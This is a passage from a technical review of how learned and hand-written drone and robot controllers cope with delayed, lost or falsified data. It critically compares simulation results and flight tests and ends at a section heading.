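Much of the difference comes from how much time the drones had to react. Ten drones under Krátký and colleagues' controller crossed their circle in about 3 s, so a 5 s delay would have lasted longer than the flight. In the two mild layouts with 150 drones, conflicts developed slowly enough that the drones could react late. In the third layout, where drones on two circles flew directly at each other, success dropped noticeably at the longer delays.

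The two studies also use different standards for acceptable failure. If the 96% counts individual drones, six out of 150 failed at the shortest delay and up to 12 failed at the longest. Krátký and colleagues would have counted failures on that scale as a breakdown. A delay limit therefore means little without the failure rate the researchers accepted.

### Learned controllers that miss messages

In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, Koirala and Campbell (2026) trained a network by imitation to steer simulated ground robots, rather than drones, past each other. The network is a generative model that starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of speeds and turns. The robot carries out the first step of this sequence, and the network then updates the rest. Each robot observes only its own goal and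 its nearest neighbour. It also exchanges messages with the other robots, and the network learned what to put in them.

With four robots and working communication, 97% of robots reached their goals and 3% collided. In a version without any messages, 31% reached their goals and 69% collided. Missing information may not explain the whole difference, because a simpler imitation-trained network that also had no messages got 62% of its robots to their goals. A controller designed to use communication may perform worse without it than a controller designed without it.

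Koirala and Campbell then switched off the messages for part of each episode, although they had not trained the network for this. For each setting, they ran 50 episodes with four robots, or 200 robot trials. The success rate fell gradually as they cut more messages. In their example runs, all four robots still reached their goals with messages cut for 75% of the time steps, but only one did at 95%.

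Two design features help explain why the robots tolerated so much loss. They could always see their nearest neighbour, because the cuts affected only the messages. They could also continue their last planned sequence of actions, which is safer than repeating a single command because the plan may already include the end of a turn.

The test's difficulty also depends on how long the gaps in communication last. If each time step lost its messages independently, the average gap would be 4 steps at 75% loss and 20 steps at 95%. The test would be much harder if a single unbroken gap covered three quarters of the episode, or if the drone lost sight of its neighbour as well as losing messages.

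*AC-MASAC* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a leader drone and several followers to fly in formation around moving obstacles. The drones flew at 10 to 30 m/s in a flat simulated area of 700 by 600 m. Communication was perfect in the main experiments. In an additional test, each drone missed a given teammate's update with a fixed probability at every 0.1 s step.

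They report that the formation held up well at losses of about 10 to 20% and became less precise at higher losses, without collisions between drones. But they describe this result only in words and give no number of runs or collision rate. Their three standard measures are whether the leader reaches its target, how well the followers keep formation, and how long the mission takes, so none of them counts collisions between followers. The followers' reward has no penalty for such collisions either, so training did not directly teach the network to avoid them.

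The test was also mild. At 20% independent loss, the chance of missing three particular updates in a row is 0.8%. A single missed update makes the data 0.1 s older, and the fastest follower flies 3 m in that time. The followers earn their full distance reward anywhere within 40 m of the leader, so a 3 m error hardly matters.

Another learned controller, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based UAV Pathfinding for Obstacle Avoidance in Stochastic Environment* (2023), had a success rate above 72% in one scenario as long as message loss stayed below 10% and sensor errors within 5%. This figure combines both disruptions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of lost messages.

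*LEARN* (2025) varies how often small quadrotors, again flown by a learned controller, exchange their positions and velocities. In 50 trials on straight routes, the success rate stayed above 95% at all the reduced exchange rates, and the rate of collisions with other drones or obstacles was below 4%. If that collision rate is a share of trials rather than of drones, at most one of the 50 trials had such a collision, which is still compatible with a true rate of around 10%. *LEARN* warns that collision risk could rise suddenly when exchanges are very infrequent.

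None of these four tests of learned controllers varies latency alone and counts collisions. *LEARN* comes closest, because less frequent updates also make the data older. Lengthening the interval between updates by 0.1 s raises the peak age of the data as much as adding 0.1 s of latency, but it raises the average age only half as much, because each update is no older when it arrives. A controller that works with a longer interval may therefore still fail when latency increases by the same amount.

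### False positions instead of old ones

GPS can also give a learned controller positions that are recent but wrong. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues studied this in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026). Their delivery drones fly on two routes, each about 10 km long, that cross and later merge. The learned controller keeps the drones apart only by changing their speed. Once a second, it raises a drone's speed by 5 knots (2.6 m/s), lowers it by 5 knots or leaves it unchanged.

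Each drone broadcasts the position that its own GPS receiver calculates, so if GPS is unreliable across the area, a drone has the wrong positions for its neighbours as well as for itself. In the simulation, every observation has a fixed probability of being false. A false observation can contain errors in all its values at once, each up to a set limit. The limits for positions are based on errors measured in cities, where signals reflected by buildings can shift a GPS position by 10 to 60 m.

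Instead of drawing these errors at random, Zongo and colleagues calculate the most harmful ones. The training algorithm already estimates a value *V*, the total reward that the controller can expect from a given situation. If *s* is one number in the observation and *κ* is its largest possible error, the false number is

*s* − *κ* × sign(∂*V*/∂*s*)

The sign function is +1 if a higher *s* would raise the expected reward and −1 if it would lower it, so the formula shifts each number as far as possible in the direction that makes the situation look worse. The formula is approximate because it treats *V* as a straight line near the true observation. Zongo and colleagues prove that the error grows at most with the square of the disturbance. If all the limits are six times larger, the bound on the error is 36 times larger, so the formula is less dependable for a 60 m shift than for a 10 m one.

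Drones trained with such false observations had almost no collisions when up to 35% of observations were corrupted, and did better than drones trained only on accurate data.

The simulated errors come and go much faster than those of a real attack, because each observation is false or accurate independently of the one before. When 35% of observations are false, the controller still gets an accurate position about two-thirds of the time and can correct its mistakes. The chance that a given ten consecutive observations are all false is about 3 in 100,000. The controller could not correct itself this way if a spoofer kept transmitting or a reflection persisted along a whole street.

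### Comparing the studies by distance

An F-16 travels much farther than a small quadrotor in the same number of milliseconds. The distance a vehicle travels on old data is the age of information multiplied by the vehicle's speed. The table uses top speed and the oldest data in normal operation, so the distance is usually shorter during a flight. The table's values for lost messages are based on one missed update.

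| Study | Controller | Age | Speed | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krátký and colleagues | Hand-written | 0.15 s | 20 m/s | 3 m | Copes |
| Krátký and colleagues | Hand-written | Over 0.2 s | 20 m/s | Over 4 m | Many more collisions |
| Liu and colleagues | Learned | 0.2 s | 30 m/s | 6 m | No collisions reported; no rate given |
| Pang and colleagues, harder route | Hand-written | 0.126 s | 165 m/s | 21 m | Circles the last waypoint |
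| Pang and colleagues, easier route | Hand-written | 0.16 s | 165 m/s | 26 m | Usually completes the route |
| Bansal and Gangwani | Hand-written | 10–15 steps | 1 cell per step | 10–15 cells | Reaches 65.8% of waypoints |

Position error is better judged relative to the space available, because distance alone does not predict the outcome either. Liu and colleagues' followers did well with positions that were 6 m out of date, but they had tens of metres of room, and 6 m is 15% of a 40 m spacing. Krátký and colleagues' quadrotors all had to pass through the middle of the same small circle, and they collided more often when the error exceeded 4 m, which is eight times the 0.5 m at which two quadrotors collide.

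By this measure, the delay in the grid experiment is very long, because the agents can cross half the grid or more before a message arrives. A real drone flying at 10 m/s covers 5 m in 500 ms. For the grid to match this, each cell would have to be 33 to 50 cm wide and the whole grid 7 to 10 m across. The drop to 65.8% might therefore be relevant to drones in a warehouse aisle, but it doesn't apply to a delivery flight in open air.

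When a controller predicts where other drones are going, its error depends on how hard they can accelerate rather than how fast they fly, so a slow but agile drone can be harder to avoid than a fast one flying straight.

The results for message loss seem to conflict even more, but the information a vehicle still has without the link may matter more than the loss rate or whether its controller is learned. Bansal and Gangwani's grid agents, which depended on messages to determine where to go, reached only 10% of their waypoints at 80% loss. The robots with learned controllers did well in the example run at 75% loss, but they had their goals from the start, could detect their nearest neighbour and had a plan to fall back on.

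In field measurements, a round trip over the public 5G network in Türkiye took about 98 ms on average. If relaying a position from one drone to another through a ground station takes as long, the position would arrive about 98 ms late, almost exactly the delay at which the fast quadrotors began to have trouble. A typical outage of 2 s on a mobile network would make the data about ten times as old as the 0.2 s in the table.

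### What simplified worlds leave out

An agent on a grid has no momentum, so it can't swing back and forth past its target, overshooting further each time. Grid experiments can therefore show the effect of missing information but not of an unstable control loop. A controller could pass every test in AgentComm-Bench and still oscillate on a real drone with the same delay. The benchmark's navigation score also doesn't count collisions.

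The delivery-drone study by Zongo and colleagues uses a point-mass model, which reduces each aircraft to a position, a speed and a heading. This is reasonable for traffic on long routes, but the model advances in one-second steps, so it can't represent a change in latency from 50 to 150 ms. Two drones closing at 20 m/s also come 20 m closer between steps, so a simulator that checks distances only once per step could miss a collision between them.

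Koirala and Campbell's robots reach any commanded speed instantly, including zero, so they have no braking distance. A robot that receives a late warning can therefore stop in time to avoid a collision that a drone could not. Liu and colleagues limit acceleration, but their model leaves out tilt, wind and altitude. Without altitude, a drone can't climb to avoid another, which makes conflicts more frequent than in reality. The model also leaves out the downward airflow from rotors, which can push a drone off course when another passes above it.

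The simulations by Krátký and colleagues and by Pang and colleagues include much more of the flight physics, but neither team tested a learned controller. Unlike the other learned controllers in this section, the one in *LEARN* had to learn to fly a quadrotor as well as avoid its neighbours. Its 50 trials are therefore probably a better guide to how a real drone with a learned controller would behave than the much larger number of runs on grids and with point masses, even though the *LEARN* trials tested slower updates and not longer delays.

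## Training methods and how they compare

Engineers can prepare a learned controller for late or missing data by training it with simulated delays, giving it the age of each message, or adding memory. They can also train it to predict what it cannot observe, or to stay where the link works. Nearly all the comparisons below come from simulations, and a few involve robots other than drones. The most informative comparisons change only one thing, such as the training data, and keep the network and the test the same.

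### Delay randomisation

Delay randomisation changes only the simulator. The simulator gives the network an older state instead of the current one, with the delay drawn from a chosen range. The network learns responses that work reasonably well across the range, even if nothing in its input shows the delay.

*QuadKAN* (2025), a paper on a controller for a four-legged robot, describes a typical way to train with delayed sensor data. At the start of each training episode, the simulator picks a random delay between zero and a maximum. It stores recent readings of the robot's own motion and gives the controller the reading from that long ago. If the delay falls between two time steps, the simulator interpolates, so with 10 ms steps, a 25 ms delay gives the average of the readings from 20 and 30 ms ago. For camera images, it picks older frames at random instead.

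How often the simulator redraws the delay also matters. Keeping the same delay for a whole episode approximates a GPS receiver with an unknown but steady delay, while redrawing it at every step approximates a link with heavy jitter, where some messages are always recent.

Some training randomises delays in the aircraft's own response to commands rather than delays in a communication link. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) trains a policy to fly a quadrotor through gaps and varies the lag in the aircraft's thrust by 40% and in its rotation by 30%. Varying these lags does not prepare a drone for a late message from the ground.

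### A swarm trained with and without delays

*Delay-Aware UAV Swarm Formation Control via Imitation Learning from ARD-PF Expert Policies* (Vera-Amaro, Luviano-Juárez and Rivero-Ángeles, 2026) tests delay randomisation on simulated drones. A leader flies five laps of a square with 30 m sides while the followers hold a V-shaped formation. The network that controls the followers learned by imitating a hand-written controller, which pulls each follower towards its assigned place and pushes it away from other drones.

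The network is small, with two layers of 64 neurons, and learned from about 120,000 examples. Its input is the follower's displacement from the leader at the last three 0.1 s steps, the follower's velocity and its assigned place. The formula for this input does not include the other followers' positions, which the hand-written controller uses to keep the drones apart.

Vera-Amaro and colleagues trained one version of the network on current data and another on data shifted back by random delays. They tested both with 5, 7 or 10 drones, 3, 5 or 8 m apart, and with maximum delays from 0.1 to 15 s. At every step, the simulator drew a new delay between zero and the maximum. All controllers were tested on the same sequence of delays, so the difference between the two networks comes from their training data.

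Averaged over all settings, training with delays reduced the formation error (the mean distance between the followers and their assigned places) by 20 to 30%. The error was also 15 to 25% lower than the hand-written controller's under the same delays. In an example with five drones 5 m apart and delays of up to 2 s, the network trained without delays soon lost the formation, while the one trained with delays held it.

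The delay-trained network can't calculate where the leader is now, because nothing in its input shows how old the data are. It probably succeeded because it learned to give gentler commands. Imitation training minimises the squared difference from the example commands, so the network's output approaches the average of the commands paired with similar inputs. If the same input can be fresh or several seconds old, those commands differ and partly cancel out in the average. A gentler controller has a lower gain and so tolerates more delay, as in the hovering calculation in the theory section. Vera-Amaro and colleagues did not test this explanation.

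They also fitted a formula for the longest delay a formation tolerates. It starts from the stability limit π/(2*K*) and assumes that the effective gain *K* rises with the number of drones *N* and falls with their spacing *D*:

*K* = *k*₀*N*^α / *D*^β

longest delay = π*D*^β / (2*k*₀*N*^α)

The constants *k*₀, α and β come from the fit. With both exponents positive and *D*^β in the numerator of the delay limit, a larger swarm tolerates less delay and a more widely spaced one tolerates more, which agrees with the simulations. Putting *D*^β in the denominator would reverse the effect of spacing. If both exponents were 1, for example, going from 5 to 10 drones would halve the limit, and doubling the spacing would restore it.

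The fitted limits differed from the simulated ones by 6 to 12%, depending on the controller. This agreement is limited evidence for the formula, which has three adjustable constants, was fitted to only nine combinations of swarm size and spacing, and was checked against the same simulations used to fit it. Vera-Amaro and colleagues call the formula a reliable predictor for learned formation control, but it has not been shown to predict the limit for 20 drones, for faster drones or for another network.

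### Why the 15-second result does not transfer

The longest delay in the swarm study, 15 s, is far longer than the fast quadrotors in the previous section could handle, but the swarm drones fly at no more than 1 m/s. If the leader keeps to the same limit, it moves at most 15 m during that delay, a distance that a drone flying at 10 m/s covers in 1.5 s.

The test for a failed run was also lenient. A run counted as unstable if the formation error exceeded 25 m or two drones came within 0.5 m of each other. A follower that always flew to where its place in the formation had been 15 s earlier could be 15 m out of position, two to five times the intended spacing, and still be within the 25 m limit.

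Redrawing the delay every 0.1 s also made the task easier, because recent positions kept arriving among the old ones. With a maximum delay of 15 s, the average delay is 7.5 s, but a follower that checked timestamps and kept only the newest position would have data about 1.4 s old on average. The study did not test a steady 15 s delay, which would be much harder.

The network's history is too short to compensate for such delays. It covers 0.3 s, a fiftieth of the longest delay, so it shows how the displacement was changing at an unknown time in the past. It contains none of the follower's commands from the seconds since then.

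Vera-Amaro and colleagues use two cut-offs for calling a setting stable, 70% of runs in their stability maps and 80% in their results table. A setting with 75% stable runs therefore counts as stable only in the maps. Even at 80%, one run in five can end with a broken formation or two drones less than 0.5 m apart. The study is good evidence that training with delays helps, but its delay limits aren't safe operating limits. The researchers also tested only in simulation and left packet loss and real flights to future work.

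### Message ages and command histories

A controller that receives the age of its data can react quickly to a fresh position and more cautiously to an old one, instead of using the same gentle response for every delay. The age is one more number in the network's input. *Enhancing Information Freshness* (2024) adds it for an underwater vehicle and also makes waiting time part of the controller's action.

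Lee and Shim (2026), in *Delay-Aware Active Triangulation with Uncertainty-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Counter-UAS*, used simulation to measure the benefit of including message ages. Their mobile observers locate an aerial target by triangulation, which combines the lines of sight from several cameras. If one camera's report is late, the lines no longer meet at the target's current position. Adding the age of information raised the share of valid triangulations by 10.6 percentage points. This is direct evidence for including message ages, but it concerns locating a target rather than avoiding a collision.

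As well as the age, the controller needs its pending commands. Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, give a simple rule for how many past commands to include:

number of commands = ⌊longest delay / time step⌋ + 2

The brackets mean rounding down. The policy runs 60 times a second, and each training episode has a random delay of between 30 and 40 ms. The longest delay is therefore 2.4 steps, and the policy receives its last four commands.

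The list of past commands has to cover the longest delay, because a command missing from it can change the drone's position as much as one on it. In the theory section's example, each command moves a drone 1 m towards a wall or 1 m away from it. If the newest observation is four steps old but the list holds only the last two commands, the drone's distance from the wall can differ by up to 4 m depending on the two missing commands. A list that covered only the average delay would leave out commands the controller needs whenever the delay was longer than average.

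By the same rule, a ground-station controller with 0.22 s of total delay needs 15 commands at 60 Hz, and one that must cover a 2.2 s outage needs 134. But if outages are rare in training, the network gets little training in using the oldest entries in the longer list.

A history of observations shows how things are moving, and a network could in principle use it to estimate an unknown delay by comparing when it commanded a turn with when the turn appeared. Bianco and colleagues compared policies that received 1, 2, 4 or 8 recent camera frames. All of them passed through a moving gap in 98.8 to 99.5% of simulated attempts. Training took 6,500 rounds with one frame and 3,500 with eight, so extra frames made learning faster without making the final policy noticeably better. Every policy also received its four past commands, so this test doesn't show how well it would do without them.

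A longer history also does not replace fresh data. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) tests a controller for a simulated swimming robot with a delay of four steps and finds that it performs better when its intermediate information is more recent. This favours keeping an onboard sensor in a drone's control loop even when a remote computer makes the main decision.

### Recurrent memory

A recurrent network carries its own summary of the past from step to step, so the designer doesn't have to choose a history length. At each step, it combines the previous summary *h*(*t* − 1) with the new observation *o*(*t*) and the last command *a*(*t* − 1):

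*h*(*t*) = *f*(*h*(*t* − 1), *o*(*t*), *a*(*t* − 1))

The most common type, long short-term memory (LSTM), also learns which parts of the summary to keep and which to overwrite.

Aikins, Jagtap and Nguyen (2024), in *A Robust Strategy for UAV Autonomous Landing on a Moving Platform*, trained a simulated drone to land on a moving ground vehicle. The input was the distance to the vehicle and the drone's velocity, rotation rate and attitude. To simulate missing data, they set all these values to zero in a share of the observations. They compared an LSTM controller with standard PPO, which has no memory, and with a hand-written controller that uses a Kalman filter. Each entry below is the number of successful landings out of 100.

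| Missing observations | LSTM | PPO | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 100 | 82 | 37 |
| 40% | 100 | 41 | 18 |
| 50% | 92 | 19 | 15 |

The hand-written controller did badly partly because it treated the zeros as real measurements. A few lines of code to reject them would probably have helped a lot, so its scores are a poor guide to how well classical control can work.

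Besides having memory, the LSTM controller explores more than PPO during training, and its critic (a second network, used only in training, that estimates how good a situation is) receives the true state. Aikins and colleagues tested these parts separately with 30% of observations missing. Extra exploration alone gave 81 landings, adding memory raised this to 92, and adding the better-informed critic raised it to 100. When they combined noise with 10% missing data, memory without that critic gave only 83 landings, compared with 92 for extra exploration alone. Memory therefore helped most reliably when training also taught the network to infer the true state.

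These results are weak evidence of how the controllers would handle long outages. If each observation is lost independently, the chance of losing a given ten in a row is only about 1 in 1,000, even at 50% loss. Aikins and colleagues randomised sensor rates between 10 and 60 Hz, so ten observations span between 0.17 and 1 s. They also retrained the controllers for each type of disturbance, so no single network had to handle all of them.

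Memory made an even larger difference in Lee and Shim's localisation task. Their recurrent controller achieved 78.1% valid triangulations, while controllers without memory achieved 0.7%. They conclude that memory is essential for compensating for delay. The gap may have other causes too, because memory would probably help a controller follow a moving target with a camera even without delay.

### Predicting what did not arrive

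Prediction compensates for delay by estimating the drone's current state from old data. Software starts from the last observed state and applies the pending commands one by one, using a model of how the drone moves. The controller can then act on the estimate much as it would without a delay. A drone's own motion is fairly easy to predict this way, but its teammates' actions are harder.

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, trained a network to predict teammates' messages. Three simulated drones map a 50-by-50 grid and regularly exchange summaries of the map and of their own activity. When a drone loses contact with both teammates, the network replaces their averaged message with a prediction based on what the drone remembers and currently observes. The prediction can influence where the drone flies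 next, but the software does not use it to update the map. This separation is sensible because a wrong prediction can't become a false obstacle in the shared map.

During training, links failed at random 30% of the time. Karakasis and Saad then compared five conditions, with ten runs for each:

| Condition | Area covered | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| All links working | 92.4% | 10.3 |
| 30% link failures, with predictor | 91.0% | 8.7 |
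| No links | 83.4% | 31.9 |
| 30% link failures, memory erased | 81.9% | 41.5 |
| 30% link failures, zeros instead of predictions | 70.3% | 54.9 |

With the predictor, the drones covered almost as much area as with perfect links. The drones did worse when zeros replaced its output than when they had no links at all, and Karakasis and Saad conclude that the zeros misled them. But the researchers seem to have trained the network with the predictor and removed it only for the test. If so, the zeros were an unfamiliar input, and a network trained with zeros from the start might have done much better. The drones without links may also have kept their predictor, which would explain why they did better than those receiving zeros.

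The area covered stayed at about 91% even when Karakasis and Saad raised the failure rate to 50%. At that rate, if random failures are the only cause, a drone loses contact with both teammates at once only a quarter of the time, and it doesn't need the predictor the rest of the time. The links also usually work at the start of each run, so the test doesn't show how well the predictions would work after a long outage.

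The collision counts matter more for safety. Even the best condition averaged 8.7 collisions per run among three drones, and in a real flight a single collision could end the mission. The predictor preserved the swarm's efficiency, but this experiment provides no evidence that it reliably keeps drones apart.

### Planning to avoid outages

All the methods so far deal with data loss after it happens. If buildings or distance cause an outage, the drone may be able to avoid it by taking another route.

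The simplest way to teach drones to stay in contact with their base station is to change the reward. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Enhanced Multi-Agent DRL for UAV-Assisted Wireless Networks with Limited Communications* (2026) subtracts a penalty that grows with the time since a drone last contacted its base station. This teaches drones to return to range before their data become too old. The penalty's weight must be chosen carefully, because a large weight could keep a drone near the base station when it should be working elsewhere.

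Shiri and Bennis (2026), in *Communication-Aware and Safety-Aware UAV Control via Predictive Latent Models*, go further and train a controller to avoid both collisions and outages. Their setup closely matches a remotely commanded drone, because the controller runs at the base station and sends a command over the radio at every step. The experiments simulate a flat square with one drone and one obstacle. The drone must fly from near the left edge to a goal near the right edge, and the base station is at the bottom, midway between them. The obstacle can block the drone's path, the radio signal, or both.

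At each step, the controller receives an image of the whole scene and compresses it into 32 numbers, half for the drone and half for the obstacle. A predictor then calculates how these numbers will change with each command. The controller can simulate a flight 100 steps ahead by repeating this calculation. Two other networks estimate the collision risk and the signal strength at each predicted step.

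Training simulates many flights and adjusts the controller to reach the goal with little effort and transmission power. A penalty rises steeply as the estimated probability of a safe flight, or the estimated reliability of the link, falls towards 95%. The safety estimate depends mainly on the most dangerous moment of the flight, because a single collision is enough to end it. The link estimate is an average over the flight, so the controller may accept a short outage. The controller first learns its flight commands at full transmission power, then learns when lower power is enough.

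Shiri and Bennis compared this controller with two reactive ones that raise their transmission power only after the signal has weakened. One has the same collision constraint as the predictive controller, and the other has only local collision avoidance. When the obstacle lay across the direct route, the predictive controller passed below it, on the side facing the base station. The reactive controllers passed above it and flew into its radio shadow.

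The difference was largest at the lowest bandwidth, where a weak signal was most likely to stop a command from arriving. The reactive controller with the collision constraint spent about 18 times as long in outages as the predictive controller, and the other reactive controller spent about 12 times as long. They finished about 3 and 2.5 times as far from the goal as the predictive controller, respectively. The predictive controller used 10 to 20% more energy for flying, partly because of its detours, but less for transmission. With strong random disturbances to the drone's motion, the two reactive controllers still spent about 7 and 6.5 times as long in outages as the predictive one.

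A flight lasts 100 steps, so even if the reactive controller was cut off for the whole flight, a ratio of 18 means that the predictive one was cut off for fewer than six steps. The ratio can therefore be 18 without the reactive controller having had a very long outage. Even a few steps can matter, though, because the drone repeats its last command while it is cut off, and its commands are accelerations. A drone that starts from rest and keeps repeating one acceleration reaches its top speed in 12 steps.

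Most of the safety benefit seems to come from the collision constraint. The reactive controller with this constraint kept its collision risk low despite long outages, while the controller without it had up to about four times the predictive controller's peak risk. The experiment therefore does not show that avoiding outages prevented collisions. It also used a single fixed obstacle, and late commands may be more dangerous among other moving aircraft.

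Real links would be harder to plan around than the simulated one. In the simulation, commands arrive within the current step or not at all, so there is no ordinary latency. The base station's image of the scene also keeps arriving during an outage, while a real ground station would often lose the drone's status data along with the command link. The controller can avoid only outages it can predict from the scene. The recordings from the field measurements do not show what caused the two-second gaps after handovers, so a map of buildings might not help the controller avoid them.

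Shiri and Bennis also tested three types of model for predicting the drone's own motion over 100 steps. A simple linear model's predictions were within one hundredth of the square's width in about 93% of cases, compared with 84% for a larger neural network and 68% for an LSTM. The simulated drone obeys nearly linear equations, which favours the linear model, but the result is still a good reason to try a simple motion model before training a large one to compensate for delay.

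### What robustness costs

A controller that has to cope with long delays may be too cautious when the link is good. In the hovering calculation, the highest gain without overshoot is about 3.7 per second at a delay of 0.1 s and 0.74 per second at 0.5 s. With no delay, a controller with the higher gain halves its position error in 0.19 s, while one with the lower gain takes 0.94 s. The slower controller is therefore less able to correct for a gust beside a wall.

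Giving the network each message's age should reduce this drawback, because the network can then respond more strongly when its data are fresh. The simulations suggest the drawback can be small. Aikins and colleagues' LSTM controller landed 100 times out of 100 when no data were missing, as did PPO, and Karakasis and Saad's drones covered about 92% of the area when no links failed at random. Neither result measures how quickly the drones could react to a sudden danger.

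Learning can also take longer, as it did for a single drone in Brunori and Iocchi's simulations. Alves Neto notes that recurrent networks need more memory and computation in training because they must process whole sequences in order. They also have more difficulty learning which of many earlier events led to a reward or a crash. In Bianco and colleagues' study, however, extra camera frames shortened training.

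The most serious risk is a delay outside the trained range. Vera-Amaro and colleagues tested the same range of delays that they used in training, so their results don't show where the network would fail. In a test by Bianco and colleagues, a camera-based policy trained only on fixed gaps passed through 98.9% of them but only 6.6% of moving ones. Training on moving gaps raised the success rate on those gaps to 99.3%. The experiment didn't test longer delays, but it shows that a policy that is nearly perfect in its training conditions can fail most of the time in others.

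Simply widening the range of delays in training may teach a policy to fly slowly all the time if most flights have delays of several seconds and the policy doesn't receive the age of each message. If long delays are rare, the policy may hardly learn to handle them. It is better to train on realistic delays, add flights with long ones, and report the results for each delay separately.

### Choosing a method

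For a short, nearly constant delay, a list of past commands is usually the best method to try first. The list should cover the longest measured delay, and the simulator should vary the delay slightly in case the measurement is wrong. Bianco and colleagues used this combination for delays of 30 to 40 ms, and their quadrotor passed through a real moving gap in 8 of 10 flights. Predicting the drone's current state is a reasonable alternative if engineers have a good model of its motion, but a recurrent network is probably unnecessary.

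When the delay varies, the controller should also receive the age of each message, and the training delays should follow the patterns of the real link. Drawing an independent delay at every step makes the task too easy, as in the swarm study. If the timestamps are missing or unreliable, a recurrent network is worth trying because it may infer the delay from how the drone responds to its commands. Designers should compare it with the same network without memory, since the benefit of memory depends on the task and the rest of the training.

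For long outages, training can teach the controller to avoid places where the link is likely to fail and to slow down as its data get older. Once the age of information passes a limit, a fallback controller should take over using onboard sensors. That limit should depend on test results and the distance to the nearest obstacle or aircraft.

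## Flight tests

Most of the controllers in the previous section flew only in simulation. In the four studies below, real drones flew on data that was late, imprecise or sent by radio. Three studies used learned controllers, and the fourth used a hand-written one. None of the researchers deliberately delayed or dropped messages during a flight, so the results cover only the delays that happened to occur.

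### Fresh motion data, old obstacle data

A lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding objects, delivers about ten scans a second on a small drone. Many learned controllers compute one command per scan, so the drone follows each command for 100 ms. The policy in *Agile in the Face of Delay* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a new velocity command 100 times a second from the latest inertial data and the most recent scan, however old that scan is. A hand-written controller on board then follows the commanded velocity.

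Software first turns each scan into a grid that holds the distance to the nearest object in each direction, and a small network compresses the grid into 32 numbers. The policy receives these numbers along with the direction and distance to its goal, its velocity, attitude and rotation rate, its last command and the desired speed. It also receives the scan's age Δ*t*, rounded to the nearest 10 ms and encoded as four numbers:

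sin(Δ*t*), cos(Δ*t*), sin(Δ*t*/100), cos(Δ*t*/100)

With Δ*t* in seconds, a scan that is 0.1 s old gives about 0.100, 0.995, 0.001 and 1.000. At such short ages only the first number changes much, and it almost equals the age, so entering the age directly as a single number would probably work about as well.

The policy can correct for the drone's own movement since a scan only if it has both the scan's age and the drone's speed. If a scan shows a tree 3 m ahead and the drone flies towards it at 4 m/s, the tree is only 2.6 m away after 0.1 s. The correction fails for objects that move on their own, and Li and colleagues list fast-moving obstacles as a remaining weakness.

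Li and colleagues trained the policy in two stages. In the first, the simulator supplied a fresh scan at every step, so the scan's age was always zero and the policy learned basic navigation. In the second, scans arrived less often and their age varied, so the policy had to learn to use the age input. They chose this order because old scans make it harder for the algorithm to learn which actions were good. They do not report results for a policy trained without the first stage, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

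### What the age input added in simulation

Li and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated flights per setting among dense obstacles at 2.5 m/s. When they reduced the scan rate from 100 to 10 scans per second, their policy's success rate fell from 93.7% to 91.1%. The success rate of NavRL, a learned controller that computes one command per scan, fell from 87.0% to 75.4%. That of EGO-Planner-v2, a hand-written planner, fell by 3.2 percentage points, so hand-written planners can also tolerate slow scans.

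They then removed parts of their system to see what each contributed, with 1,000 flights per condition on a 20 m course. In the hardest conditions, the full system outperformed a version that computed one command per scan by more than 14 percentage points. Removing the age input reduced performance by 8.4 points at the highest speed and 9.7 points at the highest obstacle density. More than half of the advantage therefore seems to come from knowing the scan's age, and the rest from computing commands more often. The benefit of the age input grew with speed, as expected if its main use is to correct for the distance flown since the scan.

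### The same policy in a real forest

Li and colleagues ran the policy on a custom-built quadrotor without further training. It flew through a cluttered room with about one obstacle per 4 m² and a forest with about one tree per 5.6 m². Its average speed was 1.3 m/s and its top speed 2.0 m/s. The lidar delivered ten scans a second, and the policy often used data more than 100 ms old. Processing a scan took about 1 to 4 ms, so computation contributed little to the delay.

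The researchers describe several successful flights in each place, including one of 30 m through the forest and one in which the drone avoided a moving obstacle. They do not say how many flights they attempted or whether any failed.

They conclude that the flights confirm the value of the age input, but the evidence is weak. The drone flew at 1.3 m/s, so it moved only 13 cm in 100 ms, compared with 40 cm at the 4 m/s of their hardest simulations. They report no real flights without the age input, and at this speed a policy without it might have succeeded too. The delay came from an onboard sensor with regular timing, so the flights did not test how the policy handles an outage of several seconds.

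### Three drones indoors and five outdoors

When several drones fly together, each one also needs data from the others. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Pathfinding for Multiple UAVs Facing Abrupt Hazardous Areas*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) flew a controller that had coped with some message loss in the simulations described earlier. A learned policy chooses how the drone turns. A hand-written safety filter changes any turn that would bring the drone too close to a hazard or another drone, and makes the drone hover if it finds no safe option.

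The hazards were simulated spheres. A ground workstation made them appear in groups at random and sent their positions to a drone once they came within that drone's sensing range.

In the indoor test, three palm-sized quadrotors called Crazyflies flew at 0.3 m/s in a 3 by 3 m space. A motion-capture system of fixed cameras measured their positions 200 times a second to within a millimetre. Outdoors, five larger quadrotors flew at a nominal 8 m/s over a 100 by 100 m area, in a wind of about 6 m/s. Their GPS positions were accurate to 1.5 to 2.5 m, and a separate short-range radio measured the distances between drones to within 10 to 30 cm. Wu and colleagues report that the drones avoided collisions in both tests, but do not say how many flights they made.

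The outdoor GPS error was larger than the 1 m safety buffer around each hazard. A drone with a 2 m position error could enter a hazard while its own data showed a safe distance. Entering a virtual hazard does no damage, but the same error beside a wall could cause a crash. Radio distance measurements protected the drones better from each other than from hazards.

The outdoor flights also left less time for delayed data to arrive. At 8 m/s, a drone crosses the 1 m buffer in 125 ms, compared with 500 ms for the 15 cm buffer used indoors at 0.3 m/s. Wu and colleagues conclude that the flights show the policy can handle communication problems, but they report no measured delay or message loss from the flights, and their evidence on message loss comes from simulation.

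### A small drone that lands on a larger one

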